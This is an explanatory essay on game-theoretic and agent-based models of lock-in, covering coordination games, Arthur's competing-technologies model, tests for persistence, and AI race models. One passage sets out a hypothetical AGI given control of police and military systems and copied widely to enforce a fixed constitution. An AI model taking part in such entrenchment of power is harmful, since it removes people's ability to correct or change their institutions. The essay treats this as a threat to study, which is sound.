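# Simulating lock-in: game-theoretic and agent-based models of AI systems and institutions

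## Lock-in, games and simulated actors

Lock-in is a state that persists because something stops the actors in it from leaving, or makes leaving hard, although they could once have reached other states. Economists have long used the word for technologies that keep their market after better ones appear. Writers on artificial intelligence also use it for a set of values, a form of government or a balance of power that is no longer open to change. Nobody can observe such a future, so some researchers write programs in which AI companies, governments, AI systems or users compete, cooperate and make promises. They then watch whether the actors end up in a state they no longer leave. Much of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

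### What counts as lock-in

The most familiar cases of lock-in come from technology. The economist Brian Arthur argued in 1989 that a product in mass use can be the better choice for each new buyer even when a rival is superior in itself. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) recounts the reasons: people have learned to use the product, its value grows with the number of other users, and large-scale production makes it cheaper. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. The United States Constitution is an institutional example of a milder form of lock-in. Americans can amend it, but in practice only with two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

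The clearest examples of lock-in for beliefs and for power are imagined. The philosopher William MacAskill gives both in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the very long run. In one, a religious zealot gains the technical means to edit his own mind and makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence can change it. In the other, the leaders of a world government can at first count on only ten years in office, but use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty.

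Discussions of lock-in often run together four properties that a state may have separately.

A state is stable if it recovers from small disturbances, and irreversible if there is no way back from it. Neither property implies the other. Driving on the left was stable in Sweden, since any single driver who tried the other side would have regretted it, but the government moved the whole country to the right in one night in 1967. For the opposite case, MacAskill asks the reader to suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change a great deal afterwards, so it need not be stable, but the world could never return to the point where either country might have become dominant.

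Separately, a state is inferior if the actors would do better in another state that was open to them. Sweden's left-hand traffic was not obviously worse than the alternative. A state is imposed if some actors hold others in it. Pope Innocent III imposed Catholic orthodoxy on southern France with a crusade that lasted from 1209 to 1229 and, by MacAskill's account, killed about 200,000 Cathars. Nobody imposed QWERTY on typists in that sense. When MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, the economist Robin Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the book's idea of "value lock-in" mixes a takeover, in which someone forces values on everyone else, with decentralised competition, in which some values win. The distinction affects how a simulation is built, because a takeover needs a powerful actor in the program and competition does not.

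MacAskill objects that defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave omits the central case, in which the people in power could change course at any time but never will. The wording "blocked or costly" partly answers this objection, because the ruler's subjects find the exit blocked and the ruler himself could leave only by giving up what he values most. MacAskill prefers a definition that doesn't mention exit, taken from *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought dates to October 2022. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty after it. This makes lock-in a strong form of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the starting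 conditions and the rules. MacAskill concedes that the definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and lesser kinds of path dependence, so anyone who wants to detect lock-in in a program has to choose a numerical threshold.

More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used "AI lock-in" in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* to mean excessive reliance on AI systems, which leaves people deskilled and exposed when the systems fail. Such reliance could lead to a state that is hard to leave, but it is a narrower subject than the persistence of values or regimes.

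### Why AI raises the question

Rulers have long tried to make their regimes permanent, but death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions have undone them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, could remove several of these obstacles at once. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over police and military systems, stores copies in many places so that no accident destroys them all, and periodically reloads the original to check that its working successors have not drifted. A human supreme court has to interpret a constitution after its founders have died, but this arrangement would preserve the founders' own interpreter unchanged.

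MacAskill worries mainly about the lock-in of values. His book compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot and then sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, identifies three claims behind this comparison: that society is at present relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The post calls all three contentious. MacAskill's own rough estimate, based on considered judgement rather than measurement, is that the variance in how valuable the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

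Waiting for evidence would not settle the dispute. Confirming a state that is supposed to last for centuries would take centuries, and history runs only once, so nobody can check whether a different early event would have led elsewhere. The decisive moment may also pass unnoticed. In MacAskill's example of the world government, it is the first ten-year term, long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out a more practical gap, which is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon deal with one another. The paper recommends, among other things, open-ended simulations of many interacting systems.

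### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number the modeller assigns to what a player gains, which can include anything the player cares about, not just money. The outcome may be one that no player wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with soldiers at the Battle of Delium. Each reasons that if his side is going to win, his own presence hardly matters, and that if it is going to lose, staying is pointless and dangerous. Each does better to run whatever the rest do, so even an army of brave men can flee before the enemy moves.

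The soldiers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a version closer to AI, two analysts, Ana and Ben, file AI-written summaries in a shared archive that both rely on. Checking a summary takes time and mostly benefits the other analyst. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

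| | Ben checks | Ben files unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana files unchecked** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben checks, Ana gets 5 by not checking and 3 by checking. If Ben does not check, she gets 1 by not checking and 0 by checking. Ben's payoffs are the same, so both file unchecked and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both checked. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

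A coordination game rewards players for making the same choice. Suppose two companies must each pick a protocol for exchanging messages between their AI systems. Protocol X is better than protocol Y, but neither is useful unless both companies pick it.

| | Second company picks X | Second company picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First company picks X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First company picks Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

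Here both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Two companies on Y would rather both be on X, but a company that switched alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0.

The difference between the games is clearest in a large population whose members meet at random and gradually switch to strategies with higher payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a rule for this, under which a strategy's share in the next round is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If 90% of the archive's analysts check at first, checkers earn 2.7 on average and the rest earn 4.6, so the share of checkers falls to 84% after one round and 75% after two, and keeps falling towards zero. If *p* is the share who check, a checker earns 3*p* and a non-checker earns 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every possible *p*. A population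 made up entirely of checkers would therefore stay that way only until one person filed without checking.

With the two protocols, the starting share determines which one the population ends up using. If *x* is the share of companies on X, the payoff is 2*x* for using X and 1 − *x* for using Y, and the two are equal when *x* is one third. A population that begins with 30% on X slips to 27% after one round and ends up entirely on Y. One that begins with 40% climbs to 47% and ends up entirely on X. A population split exactly at one third is also balanced, but any small change in the share moves it away from that point. The population can therefore settle in two states, and the starting points that lead to each state are its basin of attraction. Both states are strict equilibria, meaning that a company that switches alone does worse. A population at any strict equilibrium can resist a small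 group of newcomers who play differently.

Coordination games are therefore closer to lock-in than the prisoner's dilemma is. A population stuck on Y is in a stable, inferior state that nobody imposed, and it could have ended up on X. The unchecked archive is also stable and inferior, but those payoffs lead to it from almost any starting point. Hila nonetheless uses the term "sociotechnical lock-in" for something like the archive, in which users each sensibly delegate to AI without verifying and together wear down the standards they all depend on. Calling that lock-in in the full sense requires adding something to the payoff table, such as an earlier period when institutions or repeated dealings made checking worthwhile. Hila does argue that communication and institutional norms could hold the better outcome in place.

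### Three ways to simulate an actor

A two-by-two game table can be solved on paper. For hundreds of actors who differ from one another, researchers usually use an agent-based model, a program in which each actor follows rules and researchers observe the overall outcome instead of assuming it. Researchers build these actors in different ways.

The simplest simulated actors follow fixed rules. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who join in an activity once enough others have joined, and Hila explains the idea with a party of a hundred guests at which nobody is dancing yet. One guest will dance regardless, one will dance once one other person is dancing, one waits for two, and so on up to ninety-nine. Everyone ends up dancing. But if the guest who needed one companion needs two instead, the first dancer dances alone all evening, even though the two crowds are almost identical. Robert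 Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s also used fixed rules. Contestants submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds, and the winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

Other models let the rules spread or change. Evolutionary game theory studies how the share of actors using each strategy changes when actors copy successful ones. The players "are not required to be rational at all", according to SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*. They only need to carry strategies that others can inherit or imitate. The protocol calculation above used this approach. In other models, each actor learns from its own rewards. Hila argues that once actors in a finite population can imitate, learn and choose their partners, an equilibrium is better thought of as a resting place than as an endpoint,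 because a change in conditions can tip the population out of it. For lock-in, this raises the question of how long a state lasts as well as whether it arises.

The newest kind of actor is the LLM agent, which makes its choices by prompting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The modeller describes a situation in words, and the language model's reply becomes the agent's move. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a series of increasingly realistic simulations, beginning with numerical beliefs and an LLM in the role of a trusted authority, and ending with value-laden beliefs that the actors express in ordinary language. LLM agents make simulations more realistic, but nobody wrote the rule by which they decide, so it is harder to explain why a run ended as it did.

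Another question is what LLM agents represent. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study populations of AI agents in their own right, not merely as substitutes for human society. On that view, an LLM agent playing a voter models a person, while one playing a purchasing agent may closely resemble the software a company will actually use. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of such agents developed shared conventions and strong collective biases, although the individual agents had no such biases. They add that the experiment on conventions gave otherwise similar agents only two conventions to choose from, and that no existing system yet meets all their criteria for a society. Programs that rigidly execute a trading strategy do not qualify either, because Lee and colleagues attribute any pattern in the programs'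 behaviour to the firms that wrote them.

### Can it happen, and how likely is it?

These simulations can be used to study whether lock-in can happen under given assumptions, or how likely it is in the world. The protocol game fully answers the first question. Given its payoffs and imitation rule, a population can settle on the worse protocol and stay there, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Larger models provide the same type of evidence through the program, its runs, and further runs with altered assumptions to see which ones the result needs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* carefully describes the aim of its simulations as learning how lock-in "might" happen.

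In the protocol game, one third of all starting points lead to the worse protocol. That fraction is the chance of lock-in only if every starting point is equally likely, and nothing in the game supports that assumption. The fraction also depends on the payoffs, and falls to one fifth if the payoff for matching on X rises from 2 to 4. To turn either fraction into a forecast, researchers would have to find out what real companies gain from each protocol, how readily they switch, and where they stand today, and then test the model against cases that weren't used to build it. Even then, the forecast would have limits.

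Economists faced this problem with the keyboard. Arthur's assumptions imply that buyers can get stuck with an inferior product, but whether they do has to be tested. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in the laboratory for participants who kept using the worse of two competing products, and found none. A laboratory market is small and its participants have little invested in either product, so the result hardly rules out lock-in among governments or AI companies. It does show that an outcome can be rare even if a sound model shows it is possible. In one recommendation, Hammond and colleagues call for both more simulations of interacting AI systems and studies of how well the simulations match real deployments.

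## Deciding what would count as lock-in before building the model

Brian Arthur's model of two competing technologies shows how much a finding of lock-in depends on decisions the modeller makes before running any program. The model is small enough to work through by hand, but economists have argued for decades about what it proves. Arthur set out the mechanism in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

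### Arthur's two technologies

Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine to replace, and choose technology A or technology B. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each adoption makes a technology worth a little more to the next buyer. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the two types will arrive. Arthur uses the term "small events" for whatever determines that order, such as the day someone's old machine fails.

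The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type R** | 10 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of B |
| **Type S** | 8 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of B |

An S buyer starts with a preference of 2 for B. That preference shrinks by 0.5 for each adopter in A's lead, so she prefers A once it leads by more than 4. The same calculation applies to R buyers when B is ahead. While the lead is 4 or less, each type buys its original favourite, assuming that indifferent buyers do too. Once either technology leads by 5, everyone buys it, and every purchase extends its lead.

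Suppose the first nine buyers arrive in the order R, R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R. Technology A then has seven adopters and B has two. If the tenth buyer is an S, she would get 11.5 from A and 11 from B, so she buys A, as does everyone after her.

Until that point the lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability at each purchase. Starting from zero, it takes 5² = 25 purchases on average to reach 5 in either direction, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If R types make up 55% of arrivals, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)⁵), or about 73%. The technology that most buyers like less still takes the whole market in the other 27% of runs.

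The result depends on technologies gaining value with use. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each adopter made a technology less valuable to the next, buyers would turn to whichever technology was behind. The market would then approach an even split in almost every run, provided both types of buyer were equally likely to arrive. Arthur calls this process ergodic, meaning that different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same market shares, whereas the process with increasing returns is non-ergodic.

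It also becomes harder to influence over time. Just after A tips the market in the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next S buyer to choose B. A hundred purchases later, it would take more than 50.

This does not make the outcome bad. With equal numbers of R and S buyers, a market that uses only A has the same total value as one that uses only B. With 55% R types, a market stuck on B gives buyers 0.2 less on average than a market on A, a small loss when both technologies are worth 8 or more to everyone.

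### The dispute over inefficiency

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with avoidable mistakes. They distinguish three situations. An early choice may last without doing any harm, as when a man who once happened to part his hair on the left does so for life. A choice may also turn out badly although nobody could have known better when it was made. They call it "third-degree path dependence" only when people have a worse option although someone knew of a better one and had a feasible way to bring it about. They conclude that nobody had convincingly documented a market sustaining such a remediable error.

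They expect such cases to be rare because a remediable error is an opportunity to make money. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, but B's payoff overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Buyers who look only at their own immediate payoff will all choose A. But a firm that owned the patent on B could subsidise the early buyers and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model has no such firm, because he assumes the technologies are open to all and nobody can set their price.

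Liebowitz and Margolis support the argument with the history of the home video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with a larger cassette and four hours of recording time. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Against the common claim that the worse format won, Liebowitz and Margolis cite four magazine reviews, of which two preferred the VHS picture, one preferred Betamax's and one found no difference. Sony's head start did not lock the market in, but most households had not yet bought a recorder, so few people had to give anything up.

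The economic historian Paul David, whose 1985 article made the QWERTY keyboard famous, replied that the critics had redefined the terms. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, uses "path dependence" for any random process whose long-run outcomes depend on its history, whether good or bad. He defines lock-in as entering the basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium, which a system can escape only through an outside shock. He adds that Arthur uses the word the same way.

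David also argues that third-degree path dependence is rare by definition. If everybody would gain by leaving a state even after paying all the costs of organising the move, rational people would leave, and the state would not last long enough to be of interest. The definition therefore excludes states that are too expensive to leave, even though a different early choice might have avoided the expense. David's example is the millennium bug, the fault in programs that stored years as two digits. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) he puts the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion. Each repair was a sensible investment at the time, but part of the cost came from earlier choices about how to write dates.

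Arthur treated inefficiency as more central to lock-in. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a hostile blog post, quotes a 2012 comment in which he says the correct question is whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis mainly disputed how often this happens.

The QWERTY keyboard shows why the two issues need separate answers. The economist Neil Kay used probability theory and electronic search experiments to study its origins. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he found strong support for the claim that QWERTY was path dependent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

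David's usage is more practical for a simulation because a researcher can establish whether actors are stuck without first deciding whether they would be better off elsewhere. The researcher can then measure the loss separately by comparing payoffs across runs. David points out that an economic historian who wants to measure such a loss must simulate the history that did not happen, which is very hard to do from real data. A modeller only has to run the program again. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection still applies to what goes into the program. If the actors have no way to subsidise, negotiate or plan ahead, the modeller has removed the usual means of escape and should explain why.

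### Four tests

Researchers should set the thresholds for lock-in before they see any results. Otherwise they may end up arguing over whether a loss is large enough to count, as happened with the millennium bug. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey considered $300 billion small on a world scale. David replied that it roughly equalled a decade of foreign direct investment in emerging markets, and that nobody had said how large a loss had to be to count. Four tests cover the previous section's definition of lock-in, and each needs a numerical threshold.

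Different histories should end in different states. To check this, a researcher keeps the starting conditions and rules fixed, changes only the random numbers that determine the order of events, and counts how many runs end in each state. Arthur's model passes this test. The archive of unchecked AI summaries from the previous section fails it, because nearly every run ends with nobody checking. David makes the same distinction for random processes in general. If a process has a single absorbing state (one it cannot leave) and can always reach it, the process will end there whatever happens along the way. When a process can reach two or more absorbing states, where it ends depends on the events along the way. A researcher might require that at least two states each account for at least 10% of the runs.

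The state should also survive the removal of whatever produced it, a property called hysteresis. Suppose a government adds 3 to the value of technology A. The first S buyer then gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so everyone buys A. If the subsidy ends after five purchases, A's lead is large enough for it to keep the market. If it ends after three, S buyers choose B again, and A's chance of winning is 80%.

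In models whose actors can switch, researchers can raise a parameter until the population changes state, then lower it and see when the population changes back. In the previous section's example of two message protocols, matching on Y pays 1. If 5% of companies are always trying whichever protocol the rest don't use, a population on Y moves to X only when the payoff for matching on X rises above 19. It then stays on X until that payoff falls below about 0.05. Between those values, which protocol the population uses depends on which one it used before.

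A third test is to force some actors out of the state and watch whether they return. A population on protocol Y recovers if the researcher moves 10% of companies to X, but not 40%, because the boundary lies at one third. The size of the shock therefore has to be plausible. David's historical example is the regulation of American telephones, which had developed in a path-dependent way. Microwave transmission undermined it from the 1950s, which eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. A large enough shock will end almost any locked-in state, so reporting the smallest shock that does so is more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

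Finally, the exit time, which is the expected number of rounds before the actors abandon the state, should be long compared with a stated horizon. An exit time of 400 rounds is a little over a year if a round represents a day, and four centuries if it represents a year, so a claim about persistence means little unless the researcher says how much time a round represents. In some models researchers can derive exit times from the rate at which actors make errors, as the section on how actors adapt explains, but in others they have to run the simulation and count the rounds.

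A state that passes only the first of these tests is temporary. If it fails only the first, it is durable, but the actors were never likely to end up anywhere else.

### Measuring concentration

It is easy to see which of two technologies has won, but with dozens of options, researchers need a number that summarises how evenly the actors are spread across them. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, is the sum of the squared shares. Four options with a quarter of the users each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the index is 0.52, and if one option has everything, it is 1.

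Entropy measures diversity, the opposite of concentration. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. The same three cases give 1.39, 0.94 and 0. Because the HHI squares each share, it depends mostly on the largest options. Entropy responds more to the disappearance of small ones, so when a population is losing its minority views, the change may appear in entropy first. A later section uses measures of diversity to track the ideas of chatbot users.

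Both measures describe a population at one moment and do not show which option is in the lead. If one option replaces another as the leader with the same 70% of users, neither measure changes, even though the actors have left the first state. A researcher who wants to detect lock-in also has to record which option leads.

A recent model of AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, shows how such a measure works in practice. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, first estimated each institution's influence over testing from academic citations and the stars programmers give projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three of the 424 institutions in their data held nearly half of the estimated influence. The leading institution held about 31%, whereas the most prolific developer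 of AI models accounted for about 17% of the models.

They then built an agent-based model to find out what might produce this concentration. At every step a new evaluator arrives. With a small probability γ she publishes a new benchmark, and otherwise she chooses an existing one with a probability proportional to

*A*^α × e^(−β*O*).

Here *A* is the benchmark's accumulated authority, which rises by 1 each time someone chooses it. Cebrian and colleagues set α to 1.5, so a benchmark with four times the authority of another attracts eight times as many evaluators, other things being equal. *O* is a debt that represents the suspicion that developers have tuned their systems to the test. It also grows with use, and it fades slowly while evaluators choose other benchmarks. The parameter β sets how strongly evaluators avoid an overused test. With β at its highest value of 0.05, a debt of 10 cuts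 a benchmark's appeal by about 40%.

Cebrian and colleagues ran the model for 10,000 steps at many combinations of β and γ and calculated the HHI for each. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one benchmark dominated no matter how strongly evaluators avoided overused ones. Once γ reached about one in ten thousand, the HHI fell below 0.2 and stayed low at nearly every value of β. They conclude that the arrival of new benchmarks matters much more than penalties for overuse.

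That threshold seems to warrant caution, because the starting number of benchmarks matters as much to the result as the rate at which new ones arrive. The HHI cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of options, so a value under 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks. If γ is the probability of a new benchmark at each step, a rate of one in ten thousand adds only one benchmark on average in 10,000 steps, so nearly all of the six must have existed at the start. A run that begins with one benchmark and gains no others has an HHI of 1 whatever the evaluators prefer.

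The simulation's results also concern concentration rather than lock-in. A researcher could use the same program to study lock-in by repeating each setting with different random seeds to see whether different benchmarks dominate. Setting γ to zero until one benchmark dominates, then raising it again, would test for hysteresis. The researcher could also halve the leading benchmark's authority as a shock and measure the exit time as the number of steps before another benchmark overtakes it.

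### What a finite number of runs can show

Researchers often report that the actors in their simulations never left a state once they had settled in it. How much that shows depends on how long they watched. Suppose a researcher runs a model 40 times, continues each run for 30 rounds after it settles, and sees no exits in those 1,200 rounds. If the chance of an exit in each round is *q*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *q*)¹²⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.25%, so with 95% confidence the exit rate is no higher than that.

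An exit rate of 0.25% per round means the state lasts 400 rounds on average. The runs therefore support the claim that the state lasts at least that long on average, but not that it is close to permanent. At that average, half of all runs would leave the state within about 280 rounds. A single exit in the 1,200 rounds would have lowered the supported average to roughly 250. Supporting an average of 10,000 rounds would require about 1,000 runs of 30 rounds with no exits.

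The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that an exit is equally likely in every round. The second assumption often fails. In Arthur's model the leader's advantage grows with each purchase, so an exit would be most likely at the beginning. In a model where discontent builds up slowly, a revolt could come in round 40 after 30 quiet rounds. Forty short runs contain no information about round 40, so a researcher who suspects such a build-up needs at least a few very long runs.

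### Ruling out artefacts

A simulation can also appear to show lock-in because of how the modeller built or ran it. The most basic example is a program that makes exit impossible. In Arthur's model, buyers choose once and never reconsider, and once one technology leads by 5, no later buyer has a reason to choose the other. The model therefore passes any test of exit time, but that result is not evidence of how long a real market would stay with one technology. Letting buyers make occasional mistakes hardly changes this, because old machines count towards the lead for ever. The modeller would also have to let machines wear out, so that the leader's advantage stops growing. A good check on any program is to confirm that at least one permitted sequence of moves leads out of the locked-in state.

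Stopping a simulation too early can hide lock-in or suggest it where there is none. If a researcher ends Arthur's model after ten purchases, only 22% of runs have tipped, and the market looks as if it can support both technologies. After 100 purchases, more than 99% have tipped. In models that allow exit, a short run can make a passing phase look permanent.

Results from a single parameter setting are no more reliable. The next table shows results from Arthur's model for different amounts of value that each earlier adopter adds to a technology, with all other settings as before.

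| Value added per earlier adopter | Lead that tips the market | Average purchases until then, equal arrivals | Chance that A wins, 55% type R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 41 | 1,681 | 99.97% |

When adopters influence one another strongly, the first few arrivals decide the outcome. The market still tips when the influence is weak, but almost always to the technology the majority prefers, and the order of arrival has very little effect. A researcher who tried only the top row would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tried only the bottom row. Running a model across a range of values like this is called a parameter sweep. The form of the assumptions needs to be varied too. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off.

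Using too few random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random number generator) causes a related problem. In the 73% case, 40 runs with different seeds could easily show A winning anywhere from 59% to 87% of the time. A thousand runs would narrow that range to between 70% and 76%. If all 40 runs ended with A, B's true chance of winning could still be as high as 7%. Simulations with LLM agents also have artefacts from prompt wording, which the section on language models as players covers.

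Readers can check for these problems only if researchers describe their models fully. Many modellers use the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced in 2006. Modellers who follow it describe the model's purpose, its actors and their variables, the order of events in each step, the design ideas behind the model, the starting conditions, any outside data and the full rules. For the benchmark model, the starting conditions would include the number of benchmarks at step one. ODD doesn't cover the experiments run on a model, so researchers still have to report separately the number of seeds, the parameter ranges and the thresholds they chose for each test.

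## Choosing the actors, their options and their payoffs

Before running a simulation, the modeller has to decide who the actors are, what they can do, and what they gain or lose from each combination of choices. These decisions can settle in advance whether lock-in is possible. For example, most models of a race to build advanced AI are built around the concern that developers will cut corners on safety to finish first, but they differ on who is racing and who suffers when something goes wrong.

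### From a single choice to a race in rounds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the winning team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

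A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly lowers its safety level wins a little more often, but it adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where μ is the highest capability a team can have, *e* is the teams' enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If the formula gives 1 or more, teams take complete precautions. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take complete precautions and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Halving their enmity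 reduces it to 20%.

Knowledge can make this race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%. If they also learn each other's, it rises to 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests that knowledge can also reduce the danger. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because firms holding back together need to see what the other is doing, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once.

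*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) spreads the race over many rounds. The players are developers, which could be companies or nations, and in each round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra, and unsafe work is *s* times as fast. The faster developer collects a small benefit each round and a much larger prize at the finish, and developers who tie share both. The risk now falls on the individual developer, which loses everything with probability *p* if it always works unsafely and with half that probability if it does so half the time. A developer may also be caught working unsafely, in which case it loses that round's payoff.

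The longer the race, the less the prize matters relative to the benefits developers earn each round. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit per round at 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and speed matters most. If it takes a million, the prize is worth 0.01 per round and developers care mostly about the steady benefits.

In a short race, two unsafe developers finish sooner than two safe ones. Their payoff per round is also higher unless the risk *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is about 33% when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. But when developers copy their more successful peers, safe work spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between those values the dilemma zone, where all developers would gain if everyone worked safely, yet they end up working unsafely. Han and colleagues recommend regulation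 in this zone and warn that it could reduce welfare when the risk is below 33%. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, so the warning doesn't apply to a race that endangers other people.

### Two countries and a shared danger

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two models in which the players are countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between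 great powers.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The table uses illustrative values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 25% for *x*, so the gain is 2 before subtracting *c*.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at baseline pace** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **Only the first country accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

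With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would prefer the top row, where both hold back, to the bottom row, where both accelerate. With a cost of 3, it is a coordination game with two equilibria. Accelerating alone no longer benefits a country, but if its rival accelerates, it gets 3 by following and only 1 by holding back.

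In a multi-round version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. This can make restraint stable even when the cost is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is an equilibrium as long as each country earns about 0.11 more per round when both keep to the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 1. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's actions.

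The other RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It models the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes accumulating risks, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to other actors. The RAND papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, but in both, the prospects for cooperation improve when the shared danger is larger. The results therefore depend heavily on the size of that danger, which nobody has measured.

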